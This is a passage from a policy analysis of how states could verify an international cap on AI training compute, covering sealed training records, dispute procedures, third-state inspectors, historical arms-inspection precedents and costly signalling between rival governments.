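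Training involves far too much computation to prove this way. One minute of the example site's work takes about nine million times as much computation as the pass that zkLLM proved. At zkLLM's speed, proving that minute would take one chip about 230 years, while repeating it in the room would take one chip about two weeks. Cankaya cites a survey that expects specialised hardware to speed up proofs by a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave proving much slower than repeating the work.

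The proofs also work on whole numbers, so they don't reproduce the chips' rounding, and nobody has yet shown how to make them do so efficiently. Most systems require the state to publish the model's architecture, which a military programme may consider secret.

Proving that a sum stays under a limit should be much easier. If each of the 20,000 chips had a sealed counter reading, the state could prove that the readings add up to less than 7.5 × 10²⁵ without revealing any of them. That takes 20,000 additions instead of trillions of operations. Perry and Zhukov propose using proofs of the same family to show that a warhead stockpile obeys a treaty. The proof would be only as reliable as the counters, and today's chips don't have signed counters.

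### When a check fails

Cankaya's design distinguishes three kinds of failure. If the state can't produce a record that matches its hash, it fails the challenge outright. If the record matches but the re-computation gives a different result, the settings may be wrong, the equipment may be faulty or the record may be false. If the three clusters disagree with each other, the room releases no verdict. Cankaya says the two sides must agree in advance on an investigation to determine whether the cause was error or malice, but does not design one.

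The following ladder is one way to fill the gap. Its deadlines are illustrative and allow time for re-computation in the example room.

| Step | Who may start it | What the state opens | Deadline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine check | Neither side; it follows a fixed calendar | 20 random records, in the room | 1 week | The three clusters, if unanimous |
| Repeat | Either side, after any failure | The same records, on replacement hardware | 1 week | The three clusters, if unanimous |
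| Wider sample | The rival, if the failure persists | 100 more records, half of them from around the failed one | 3 weeks | The three clusters, if unanimous |
| Diagnosis | Either side | Software settings, fault logs and repair records, shown only to engineers from third states | 4 weeks | The engineers, who report a cause |
| Ruling | Either side | Nothing further | 2 weeks | A panel from third states, which finds error, breach or neither |

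The first three steps reveal nothing new outside the room except whether the records passed. People see secrets only at the fourth step, and they are not the rival's people. If the panel cannot decide, the rival could ask for a challenge inspection.

Software can't replace the panel. *Smart treaties* (2025) examines proposals for treaties that enforce themselves through computer code and concludes that they would still need a trusted third party to arbitrate. The panel could only establish the facts, and the rival's government would decide how to respond.

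The whole ladder takes 77 days, but the example site could reach the cap in 58 days at full speed, so a cheater could finish the prohibited run during the dispute. One remedy is to require the site to pause training from the third step onwards, although this would give the rival a reason to start disputes. A less harsh remedy is to check new records more often during the dispute.

Random hardware errors are too rare to explain many failures. Baker and colleagues cite two studies, one that puts memory errors at no more than about one per billion device-hours and another that puts them at no more than about thirty. Even at the higher rate, the example's 48 million chip-hours would contain only one or two errors. The chance that one of them fell within 20 randomly chosen minutes is about 1 in 5,000. Baker and colleagues would deal with such errors by repeating the computation.

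Wrong settings are a more likely innocent cause, for example when an engineer updates the software and forgets to change the manifest. Because re-computation is exact, an honest state can clear itself by trying other software versions until one reproduces the recorded result to the last bit. The commitment fixed that result before anyone complained, so a cheater would have to find settings that exactly reproduce an invented result, which is practically impossible.

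Approximate re-computation does not avoid this problem, because the two sides have to agree how large a difference to tolerate. The sampling formula then also gives the chance of a false alarm against an honest state. If 1 per cent of honest records failed by accident, 20 checks would produce at least one false alarm 18 per cent of the time, and 300 checks would do so 95 per cent of the time. The two sides should therefore measure the rate of accidental failures in trials on unclassified training runs before they rely on the system.

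### Refusals, fishing and lost records

Shavit's comparison of verification to a financial audit, in which refusing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt, is too simple for a military site. A randomly chosen minute may contain material that the state would never put in a room with the rival's computers, and Iraq's obstruction in the 1990s shows how badly a rival can misread a refusal.

The agreement could allow a few refusals and compensate with a larger sample. If the state may withhold 2 of 20 chosen records, a cheater will withhold false ones, and the chance of catching it falls from 98 to 72 per cent. Choosing 40 records and allowing the same two refusals brings the chance back to 98 per cent. Any further refusal would count as a failed check. An honest state could then withhold a few of its most sensitive records, and the rival would lose almost nothing except time.

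The rival can also abuse the system. If it could choose which records to challenge, it might focus on the days around a military exercise and learn from the state's refusals what mattered. Routine checks should therefore use only random draws. The rival would still need a small annual allowance of chosen challenges for when its intelligence services suspect something specific. The state can also choose not to publish the version of the manifest that Cankaya would allow, since labels on the traffic would reveal the schedule.

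Deliberate faults are harder to control. The rival's cluster could be programmed to disagree whenever the data contain something of interest. If the rules tolerate one fault in 20 checks, there are 21 possible outcomes (no fault, or a fault in any one of the checks), which can carry just over four bits of information. That is too little to steal weights but enough to answer four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the training data include images of a certain base. A tolerance of one or two faults a year would be safer than a percentage, and third-state engineers should examine any cluster that exceeds it.

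Honest states will also lose some records when disks fail, so they would eventually be found guilty if every loss counted as a breach. But if losses carried no penalty, a cheater would destroy its false records and claim they were lost. The state should therefore have to report losses before each draw, and a record that disappears after the rival has chosen it should count as a failed check.

If a loss is reported in time, the rival can assume that the chips worked at full speed in the missing segments. If the example site lost 10 per cent of its records, its highest possible total would rise from 40 to 46 per cent of capacity, still well below the cap at 58 per cent. A cheater would need less undeclared work in the remaining segments to exceed the cap, so 20 checks would catch it with 94 per cent probability instead of 98, and it would take 28 checks to get back to 98. At a loss of about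 30 per cent, the assumed total would reach the cap, and the state could no longer prove its claim from the log.

The agreement must also set how long the state keeps the records. Old records are useful to the rival because better software may later detect a forgery that was missed at the time. But the archive contains the weights and training data of a secret programme, and a thief would need only one copy.

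## Inspectors from states that both sides trust

Engineers and a panel from third states may have to settle a dispute over sealed records, because neither side would accept the other's people as judges. Third-state inspectors could also do the necessary routine checks, confirming that the racks hold the chips listed in the records, that the taps are on the right cables, and that nobody has tampered with the secure evaluation room. The rival would most trust its own staff to do this work, but they are the people the declaring state would least want in the building.

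Both governments have to trust the inspectors, for different reasons. The declaring state, which hosts the inspectors, fears that they will pass on what they see. The rival fears that the host will bribe or pressure them, or that they won't know enough to notice a rack of dummy chips. Measures that reassure one side often worry the other. For example, short visits under constant escort limit what inspectors can leak, but also make them easier to fool.

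### Who chooses them, and who vets them

The two sides have to settle which states supply the inspectors, who approves each person, what the inspectors may see, what they may report, and who checks their work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, has had rules on most of this since its 1972 model agreement for states without nuclear weapons, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*. The host state must consent to each inspector. If it refuses one, the agency proposes another, and repeated refusals go to the agency's board. The host can insist that inspectors study its most sensitive design information on its own premises. The agency may not pass what it learns to other states, except what its board needs to know.

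Under that model, only the host can reject an inspector. Rival states would each need a veto. For example, they could list twelve acceptable states and each strike out four. At least four would remain, and neither side would have picked them.

Vetting individual inspectors would reduce the risk of spies but not remove it. Suppose the rival has secretly recruited 3 of the 60 approved inspectors, and each visit uses 6 drawn at random. The chance that at least one of the recruits takes part is 28 per cent for one visit and 72 per cent over four. The host should therefore assume that anything any inspector sees will eventually reach the rival, and decide what to show on that basis.

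Bribery by the host is easier to guard against. If all six inspectors must sign a favourable report, the host can't get one by bribing only three of them. But one inspector working for the rival could then refuse to sign and cause a false alarm. A refusal should therefore lead to a second visit by a new team rather than a finding of guilt.

### Three tests of neutrality

The armistice that stopped the Korean War in July 1953 let both sides replace troops and weapons but not add more. The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was to check this with inspection teams. The UN side nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the communist side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. "Neutral" meant only that a country's combat troops had not fought in Korea. The commission reported to a Military Armistice Commission, which passed the reports to the two opposing commanders, according to Jonsson's study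 of the supervisory commission.

The teams moved freely in the South, but according to Time, the communist members obstructed inspection in the North wherever there were violations. North Korea, which had almost no air force at the armistice, reportedly had about 600 aircraft by June 1956, 400 of them jets. *Arms Inspection In Korea*, a press report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, says that the opposing side's radar and other intelligence had revealed violations that the Swedish and Swiss members could not go and confirm.

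The South wanted the teams out as well. In August 1955 its government gave them an ultimatum to leave, which all four members rejected, according to Papers Past's *South Korean Ultimatum*. By the following May only three teams were left on each side. The UN Command then ordered the teams out of the South. Papers Past's *Expulsion in Korea* reports that the Command turned down a communist offer to accept a temporary withdrawal in exchange for the right to make periodic inspections later. The North's obstruction may not have been the only motive, since the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Efforts to Secure the Withdrawal of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission* groups its papers on the expulsion with those on bringing advanced weapons into Korea.

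The commission kept meeting for decades after its inspections ended. Stars and Stripes (2007) covered its 3,000th meeting, which Swedish, Swiss and Polish delegates attended although North Korea had not recognised the armistice since 1991. The commission's main flaw was that each side picked two members, so it was divided along the same lines as the conflict it was supposed to judge. Requiring both sides to approve every state on the list avoids that.

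After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a stronger body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), to find and destroy Iraq's most dangerous weapons. UNSCOM relied on governments for experts and information. More than 30 governments gave the UN teams intelligence in the 1990s, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002), though apparently only a handful took part in covert collection.

UNSCOM did some of that collection itself. Time reported that Scott Ritter, a leading inspector and former US marine, persuaded Israel's intelligence service to supply scanners that could pick up the radios and mobile phones of Iraqi security units. Inspectors at first carried the scanners in backpacks. The aim was to learn how Iraq hid its weapons, but in January 1999 Arms Control Today described press reports that the information had also helped Washington choose targets for its December 1998 air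 strikes.

A second operation took place without UNSCOM's knowledge. Gellman (1999) reported in the *Washington Post* that American intelligence had placed agents and equipment in the UN teams for three years to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the technicians who installed and ran UNSCOM's equipment hid antennas in it to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The eavesdropping had nothing to do with finding banned weapons. US spokesmen refused to comment directly on the report.

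*Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999) reported that officials worried the uproar over the alleged spying could harm other UN disarmament work. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments.

Changing who employs the inspectors deals with divided loyalty, but it would not have exposed an antenna hidden inside an approved device. At a secret data centre, the host should examine every instrument before use, and no instrument that has been near the racks should leave. The first operation needs a different rule, because UNSCOM had authorised it. The rival may tell the inspectors where to look, but the inspectors should collect no intelligence of their own and should send back only the agreed verdict.

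Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments, many of which trusted it partly because Switzerland was neutral. In 2020 the *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so that they could read customers' messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known since 1993. China and the Soviet Union were never customers, and Beijing would probably be just as wary of inspection equipment from a neutral country, because a supplier's nationality doesn't show who controls it.

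### Which states have the skill and the independence

Inspectors at an AI site need to know how a large cluster works, how its firmware starts and what a counterfeit part looks like. Their home state should also not depend too heavily on either side for chips, cloud computing or defence. Few states have both the expertise and the independence.

| State | Relevant experience | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
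| Switzerland | Runs a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips | Relies on American chips; Crypto AG |
| Singapore | Large data-centre industry serving American and Chinese firms | Commercial ties to both sides; hosts US warships |
| India | Many chip designers and software engineers | Border dispute with China |
| Brazil | Decades of mutual nuclear inspection with Argentina | Few large AI clusters; close ties to China through BRICS |
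| Norway | Developed warhead inspection methods with Britain | Member of NATO |

Almost every state with the skill to inspect AI training acquired it on American chips. Neutrality can also lapse. Of the original members of the neutral commission that supervised the Korean armistice, only Switzerland is still outside NATO. Poland, Sweden and both successors of Czechoslovakia have joined. The two sides should therefore review their list of states every few years.

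A mixed team is the most realistic choice. States with large data centres could supply engineers, and states with a record in nuclear inspection could supply inspectors who know how to search a hostile site without starting a quarrel. To address the rival's worry about competence, both sides could build an unclassified practice cluster, plant dummy chips and broken seals in it, and record how many each team finds.

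### Inspection under the host's rules

Managed access means that the host may hide things unrelated to compliance if it still shows that it is complying. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most developed rules for it. Under its rules, the host may remove secret papers, cover equipment, switch off screens and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present. It may also open only a set number of buildings, which inspectors choose at random. If the host denies full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to prove compliance in another way.

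These rules matter most in a challenge inspection, which any member of the convention can demand at any site in another member's territory. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The accusing state may ask to send an observer. The host can refuse the observer, but the final report must record the refusal.

The convention allows the host to keep inspectors outside the perimeter for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. The inspection itself lasts at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it. A chemical plant is hard to clean completely in 108 hours, but in that time a state could truck out hundreds of servers, and it could delete a model in minutes. The convention partly addresses removal by requiring the host to start recording vehicles leaving the site no later than 12 hours after the team arrives. An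 AI agreement would need much faster entry, or sealed records and cameras already in place.

The United States and China both belong to the convention, so both have in principle agreed to let international teams inspect their military sites at short notice. But no state is publicly known to have demanded such a "challenge inspection", perhaps because an accuser that finds nothing loses credibility and invites a challenge in return. The US law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. An AI agreement would probably have the same exception, whether or not it was written down.

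### Showing only a yes or a no

Covering equipment doesn't help when the measurement itself contains the secret. The radiation from a nuclear warhead can prove that the warhead is real, but the full spectrum also reveals its design. An information barrier solves this by enclosing the detector and its computer in a sealed unit that compares the reading with agreed limits and lights a green or red lamp.

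The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed such systems between 1996 and 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative, so that the IAEA could monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons while it was still in secret shapes. A prototype measured closed containers and showed only whether plutonium was present, whether it was weapons-grade and whether its mass exceeded a threshold. The work demonstrated that the approach was feasible, but the governments never put it into use.

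Britain and Norway tried a related approach from 2007, to find out whether a state without nuclear weapons could help verify the dismantling of a nuclear warhead. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Norwegians played the nuclear power, British staff played the inspectors, and radioactive cobalt stood in for the warhead, so mistakes could not reveal real secrets. The two countries also jointly built an information barrier. In a further exercise in 2010, they practised managed access at a British site.

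The host must be confident that an information barrier leaks nothing, and the inspectors must be confident that its green lamp lights only when the item passes. A common method is to build several identical units. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and another to take apart, and the used unit never leaves the site. This works for a simple radiation detector but not for complex electronics, so an inspector's device for a data centre should do as little as possible. It could read a chip's serial number, check it against a sealed list and light one of two lamps.

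### The naval-reactor precedent

Submarines provide the closest legal precedent for checking a secret military programme. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons but lets them use uranium to power warships. Carlson (2021), in *Can Verification Measures Apply to Nuclear Material in Non-Proscribed Military Use*, says the drafters seem to have left this fuel outside compulsory inspection to protect classified information. A state could therefore remove uranium from inspection by calling it submarine fuel.

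The committee that drafted the IAEA's model agreement dealt with the problem in paragraph 14, as the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation recounts in VCDNP (2023). Rockwood (2017), in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards*, who for years handled the agency's legal work on inspections, sets out the steps:

1. The state tells the IAEA about the activity and confirms that it has not promised to use this material only for peaceful purposes.
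2. It declares that the material will not go into nuclear explosives while normal inspection is suspended.
3. The state and the agency make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances of the suspension. Inspection resumes as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.
4. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material, and of any exports.
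5. The agency must agree to the arrangement, but its agreement covers only matters such as timing, procedures and reports. It may not involve approval or classified knowledge of the military activity.

The last rule limits what the agency can demand, but a state may still offer more, and Carlson argues that it often should. The committee wanted to keep the suspension as narrow as possible to avoid creating a loophole. Carlson thinks the agency's board should reject an arrangement if inspectors can show that it is too weak. He also thinks that many imagined ways of diverting the fuel are implausible, so looser checks than usual may be enough.

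In the last century, Canada came closest to using the procedure for suspending inspection. In the late 1980s it planned to send uranium to a nuclear-armed state and get it back as reactor fuel for submarines. One Canadian option would have suspended inspection before the uranium left the country. The IAEA's staff wanted the suspension to begin as late as possible, after the finished fuel had returned. Canada dropped the submarines before it and the IAEA reached an agreement. By the IAEA staff's logic, an AI agreement should keep chips under ordinary checks while they are on order or in storage, and exempt them only once they are inside the secret site.

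Brazil negotiated different wording in the 1990s. Its agreement refers to "special procedures" for submarine propulsion instead of a suspension of inspection, because Brazil and Argentina regard propulsion as a peaceful use.

The first completed arrangement may come from AUKUS, the 2021 pact under which Britain and the United States are helping Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Australia reported in June 2026 that talks with the IAEA were continuing, including on how to divide the new facilities for accounting purposes, and that inspectors had already visited relevant locations and taken environmental samples (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 11*, 2026). In September the three partners said the finished arrangement would go to the agency's board "for appropriate action" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *UK Right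 of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, 2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report* said that no country had concluded an arrangement by November, though Brazil and South Korea were also in talks.

The rule's scope is still in dispute after more than fifty years. IAEA staff knew of no formal definition of a permitted military activity, according to notes of one discussion that the agency published. Critics also point to the amount of material involved. A paper that the IAEA circulated says the AUKUS submarines are expected to use 4 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for 160 nuclear explosives.

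China wants all the IAEA's member states to decide how the agency monitors submarine fuel. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports the US position that the agency already has the authority to negotiate with each country. The AUKUS partners add that these negotiations should stay confidential. If China ran a secret training programme under a compute cap, each government might well adopt the other's argument. A rival that had no part in designing an inspection has less reason to believe its result, so the two sides should agree on the inspection rules before either uses them.

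Paragraph 14 transfers well to counting chips but badly to checking how they are used. The number and type of chips correspond to the total quantity and composition of the fuel, and inspectors learn nothing about their military purpose. In the Korea Herald's *S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine program poses no proliferation concerns*, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, described the main technical challenge as accounting for the uranium between a submarine's departure and its return. Uranium that has gone into a bomb is missing afterwards, but training a prohibited model leaves a chip unchanged, so an arrangement copied from paragraph 14 could support a claim about a site's capacity but not about its use.

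### A visit to the example site

The 20,000-chip site is large enough to break the cap, so its inspectors have to support the sealed records as well as count the chips. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work, visitors to a data centre could count chips, look for tampering, audit security and set up cameras almost immediately with current technology.

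Suppose the state has declared that all the chips at the site together performed fewer than 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, and the evaluation room's checks have supported this. That leaves 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations before the cap of 10²⁶. About 2,890 chips running at full speed could perform that many in those 100 days if the state had moved them elsewhere and left dummies behind. The inspectors therefore need a good chance of detecting that many dummies.

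Six inspectors arrive from four states. They leave their phones and watches outside and use instruments that stay at the site between visits. Escorts have covered screens, cable labels and anything else that might show what the programme is for.

The inspectors start with the count. The site has 625 racks of 32 chips each, and three pairs of inspectors who spend a minute on each rack can finish the count in about three and a half hours.

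They then test whether the racks contain the chips listed in the records. A random draw picks 30 chips from the state's sealed list, and the state opens only those entries. At each rack, a technician slides out the server under a cover with a small window for the serial number. Because a dummy could carry a genuine label, the chip signs a fresh random number to prove its identity and runs a short test program. If 2,890 chips were missing, 30 checks would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of the gaps.

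Pulling out servers interrupts training, so the visit should coincide with planned maintenance. That gives the state time to borrow chips from another site for the day, so the inspectors also check seals on the rack doors. A good seal is a loop of optical fibre whose strands form a random pattern of light when an inspector closes it. The inspectors compare the pattern with a photograph from the previous visit. Removing 2,890 chips would mean opening at least 90 racks, so checking 30 of the 625 rack seals would again give a 99 per cent chance of finding a broken one. The inspectors check every seal on the taps, the power meter, the cameras and the evaluation room, because a single breach there could be enough to falsify the records.

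The state might also have chips that are not on its list. The inspectors pick 30 more chips directly from the racks and check that each is listed. They also ask to see every room large enough for racks, because 2,890 unlisted chips would fill about 90 racks and draw almost 3 megawatts. If a room is too secret to enter, the state can let them measure the power flowing into it instead.

The wording of the result needs as much care as the search. The IAEA model would have inspectors state how much is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. After 30 successful checks, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 1,900 chips were missing. But anyone who knows the size of the sample can work out that 1,900 is 9.5 per cent of the total, and that the site therefore has 20,000 chips. The report should contain no such figure. Even 1,900 missing chips at full speed would add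 only 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations and leave the site's total below the cap, so the inspectors can sign this line:

> Site K, second period: no discrepancy found that could bring the site's total to 10²⁶ operations.

The agreement would allow only two other reports, "discrepancy found" and "unable to conclude". Under the IAEA's rules, the board can also act on a finding that inspectors were unable to verify, so a host gains nothing by turning inspectors away. The report identifies the site by a random label and gives no location or reasons.

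The inspectors' notes stay at the site in a safe that opens only with both the host's key and the inspectors' key. Occasionally, a team from other states on the list repeats the visit with a new random draw and compares its findings with those notes.

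## Costly signals that a cheater would avoid

When inspectors sign "no discrepancy found", they vouch only for the site they visited. The rival may still suspect a second site, or a forgery that went undetected in the evaluation room. Another promise from the declaring state would do little to remove this suspicion, because a cheating state would make the same promise. The state will be more persuasive if it does something that a cheater would lose too much by copying.

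### Who pays for the signal

*Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces one form of this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling. In the 1950s, Schelling used game theory to work out how the United States could make others believe its threats to fight for distant interests. He concluded that a state can tie its own hands, so that going back on its word would seriously harm it or be impossible.

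*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes sunk costs from tied hands. A state that sinks costs bears them at once, for example by mobilising troops, and can't recover them whatever it does next. A state that ties its hands bears a cost only if it breaks its word, for example because voters punish a leader who backs down. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more types. Installment costs fall due later whatever the state does, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are borne at once, but the state can recover them by keeping its word, as with a returnable deposit.

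Whether any of these costs proves honesty depends on who bears them. Suppose that being believed is worth 10 to an honest state, because it avoids an arms race. It is worth 25 to a cheater, which avoids the arms race and also gets to finish its prohibited model undisturbed. If the rival believes any state that sends the signal, the signal separates the two when

cost to the honest state < 10 and cost to the cheater > 25

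Spending money can't distinguish an honest state from a cheater, because it costs both the same and the cheater gains more from being believed. Both would pay 8 and neither would pay 30, so neither price separates them. A price of 20 is the worst, because only the cheater would pay it. The cost therefore has to fall mainly on states that cheat.

Sunk costs look more promising in the crises that Fearon had in mind, where a state determined to fight for a territory values it more than a bluffer does and so may be willing to spend more. Under a compute cap, however, the dishonest state has more to gain from being believed than the honest one. Governments may also rarely spend money just to send a signal. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) reviewed the examples scholars usually give and found almost no clear-cut cases.

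### A first step of the right size

Fearon's theory is mostly about threats, whereas the declaring state wants to reassure its rivals. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) showed that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks to cooperate.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) gives a numerical version of Kydd's model. In each of two rounds, two states choose simultaneously whether to cooperate. Any state gets 0 if neither cooperates and loses 1 if it cooperates alone. A trustworthy state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other's cooperation. An exploitative state gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if it exploits the other. First-round payoffs are multiplied by α, so α = 0.5 makes the first round half as important as the second. Each state initially believes with probability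 *t* that the other is trustworthy.

If *t* is below one half, a trustworthy state won't risk the second round without some reassurance. Suppose that each state will cooperate in the second round only with a partner that cooperated in the first:

- A trustworthy state that cooperates from the start expects α(3*t* − 1) in the first round and 2*t* in the second. If it holds back, it expects α*t* and then nothing.
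- An exploitative state that cheats at once expects 2α*t* and then nothing. If it pretends to be trustworthy, it expects α(2*t* − 1) now and 2*t* later, when it exploits the trust it has won.

The first round therefore reveals which kind of state is which when

2*t* ≤ α ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*)

At *t* = 1/3, the first step should be worth between 0.67 and 2 times as much as the second. A smaller step would give up so little that exploitative states would take it to appear trustworthy, and a larger one would be too risky for trustworthy states. The range narrows as distrust deepens, to between 0.20 and 0.25 at *t* = 0.1, but it never disappears.

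Two very suspicious states should therefore start with an agreement worth perhaps a fifth of the one they want. But in the model, each side sees what the other did in the first round. A state that trains in secret shows its rival nothing by staying under a limit, so its first step has to be an act the rival can observe.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, mostly undergraduates, who played for small sums and produced 8,046 observations. The results matched the direction the theory predicted. Trustworthy players sent less than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Trustworthy pairs also cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

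They still cooperated much less than the theory predicts. The highest cooperation rate was just over 40 per cent across all levels of initial trust, and 54 per cent when players knew that their partner had a two-in-three chance of being trustworthy. When that chance was one in three, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

Some of this caution was a mistake. In one set-up, cooperating in the first round would have earned a trustworthy player 91 cents on average, against 65 cents for holding back. Among trustworthy players who should have cooperated, those who held back guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated. The players were students, and intelligence chiefs may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that a well-designed signal will get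 the response it deserves.

### Gorbachev's cuts

On 7 December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years, asking nothing in return. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary by 1991 and disband. Assault-landing and river-crossing units would also leave.

Kydd applies the model to Gorbachev's attempts at reassurance. Which units a state withdraws matters more than how many, because it needs forward tank divisions and river-crossing equipment much more for a surprise attack than for defence. Giving them up would therefore hurt an aggressor more than a state that wanted to be left alone. Western intelligence could also watch the divisions leave.

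The signal was still ambiguous. The Soviet economy was in trouble, so Moscow had a reason to save money whatever its intentions, and the Warsaw Pact would still have far more tanks than NATO after the cuts. The cuts were also only a promise on the day of the speech. In Quek's terms, much of the cost was due in installments, and the Soviet Union could have stopped making the cuts partway through. George H. W. Bush's new administration spent the first months of 1989 reviewing its policy before responding.

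In November 1990, the two alliances signed a treaty limiting tanks and other heavy weapons in Europe, with on-site inspections. Communist governments across Eastern Europe had fallen since the cuts of 1988, so nobody can say how much those cuts contributed to the treaty. But even after such large and visible cuts, the West wanted a treaty it could verify. A state that trains AI models in secret has no signal to offer that is as easy to observe as the withdrawal of a tank division.

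### How the other side reads a signal

Experiments suggest that senders overestimate what a sacrifice will achieve. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016) reports three experiments in which some players were randomly given a stronger reason to stand firm. Those players were more likely to sink costs to show it, but opponents who received this signal were no more likely to give way than those who did not. In two of the experiments, one online and one with a sample from MIT, even a threat that cost nothing deterred 51 and 56 per cent of recipients.

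In a later study, Quek asked 1,707 American adults about a country that threatens war over territory. Each participant read about one type of signal at one of three cost levels, then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Type of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
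| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Sunk costs and tied hands made the threat more credible than no cost only when the cost was high. Installment costs had no statistically significant effect even when they were high, perhaps because people discount future payments. Only reducible costs made the threat more credible when they were low. If the same holds for reassurance, the declaring state should prefer a deposit to a payment, and one large act to several small ones.

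That assumption is very uncertain, because the respondents judged a threat by an unnamed country, not a promise of restraint by a known rival. Reassurance may well be harder to make credible than a threat. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of the US public, found that people took the mobilisation of even a small part of another country's army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not regard the removal of even a large part as conciliatory.

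Politicians may read signals better than the opponents in Quek's study did. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) put a similar question to decision makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both sunk costs and tied hands affected how they judged another state's resolve. But they differed widely in how credible they found the signals, and these differences were associated with their general outlook on foreign policy, not their military or political experience. The same signal could therefore convince one government but not its successor.

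### Five acts for the example site

The declaring state in the running example could take any of the following steps. The times are rough estimates.

| Act | What it shows | How fast the state can reverse it | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put about 8,430 chips in a third state's custody | The site can't break the cap in 100 days | Days or weeks if the chips are abroad, and the custodian would notice | The number and type of chips handed over, and probably the site's remaining strength |
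| Limit the site's power supply | Energy use stays below a ceiling | Minutes for a switch; months for a missing transformer | The site's power draw, and its location if anyone checks |
| Accept automatic penalties | The state expects to pass the checks | The notice period for leaving the agreement; a deposit stays where it is | Almost nothing about the programme |
| Protect whistleblowers in law | The state accepts a higher risk of exposure | Weeks to repeal the law; a day to start intimidating staff | Possibly secrets unrelated to the cap |
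| Open civilian runs to inspection | The size of civilian runs, including models the armed forces later adapt | A day, by expelling the inspectors | Companies' methods, some of which the armed forces may share |

**Custody of chips.** The 8,430 chips in storage would be worth about $330 million. If the chips are useful for five years, leaving them idle for 100 days wastes about $18 million. An honest state and a cheater both lose that amount, but the cheater loses more, as the test requires, because it also gives up its prohibited run.

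Giving up the chips would also hurt the honest state. At 40 per cent utilization, its remaining chips would perform 4.0 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, instead of the planned 6.9 × 10²⁵. Training for longer wouldn't solve this. Reaching the planned total would take 173 days, and in that time the smaller site could break the cap by running at full speed. The state would have to use its chips more efficiently or accept a smaller model. It would also worry that the custodian might keep the chips in a crisis.

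A cheater with a hidden site can easily pass this test by handing over 8,430 chips and training the prohibited model on others. Custody is therefore convincing only if the chip accounts already show that a large hidden stock is unlikely.

The state could limit the site's power by removing a transformer, so that the building can't receive more than about 11.6 megawatts, the highest draw at which energy use can prove compliance. But the limit could slow even an honest run, and a cheater could supply the other 8.4 megawatts needed for full speed with nine truck-mounted one-megawatt generators. This is a weaker signal than custody because the chips never leave the building. It suits a site that has finished training and is supposed to stay mostly idle.

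**Automatic penalties.** A penalty *F* that follows directly from a panel's finding, with no further vote, ties the state's hands. If the checks catch a cheater with probability *q* and wrongly condemn an honest state with probability *r*, the penalty separates the two when

*rF* < 10 and *qF* > 25

A state can't make up for inaccurate checks by agreeing to harsher punishment. A penalty can deter cheaters and still be acceptable to honest states only if *q*, the chance of catching a cheater, is more than two and a half times *r*, the chance of wrongly condemning an honest state. If the checks catch 30 per cent of cheaters and wrongly condemn 2 per cent of honest states, any penalty between 84 and 500 will work. If they still catch 30 per cent of cheaters but wrongly condemn 15 per cent of honest states, the penalty would have to be above 83 to deter cheaters and below 67 for honest states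 to accept it, so no penalty works.

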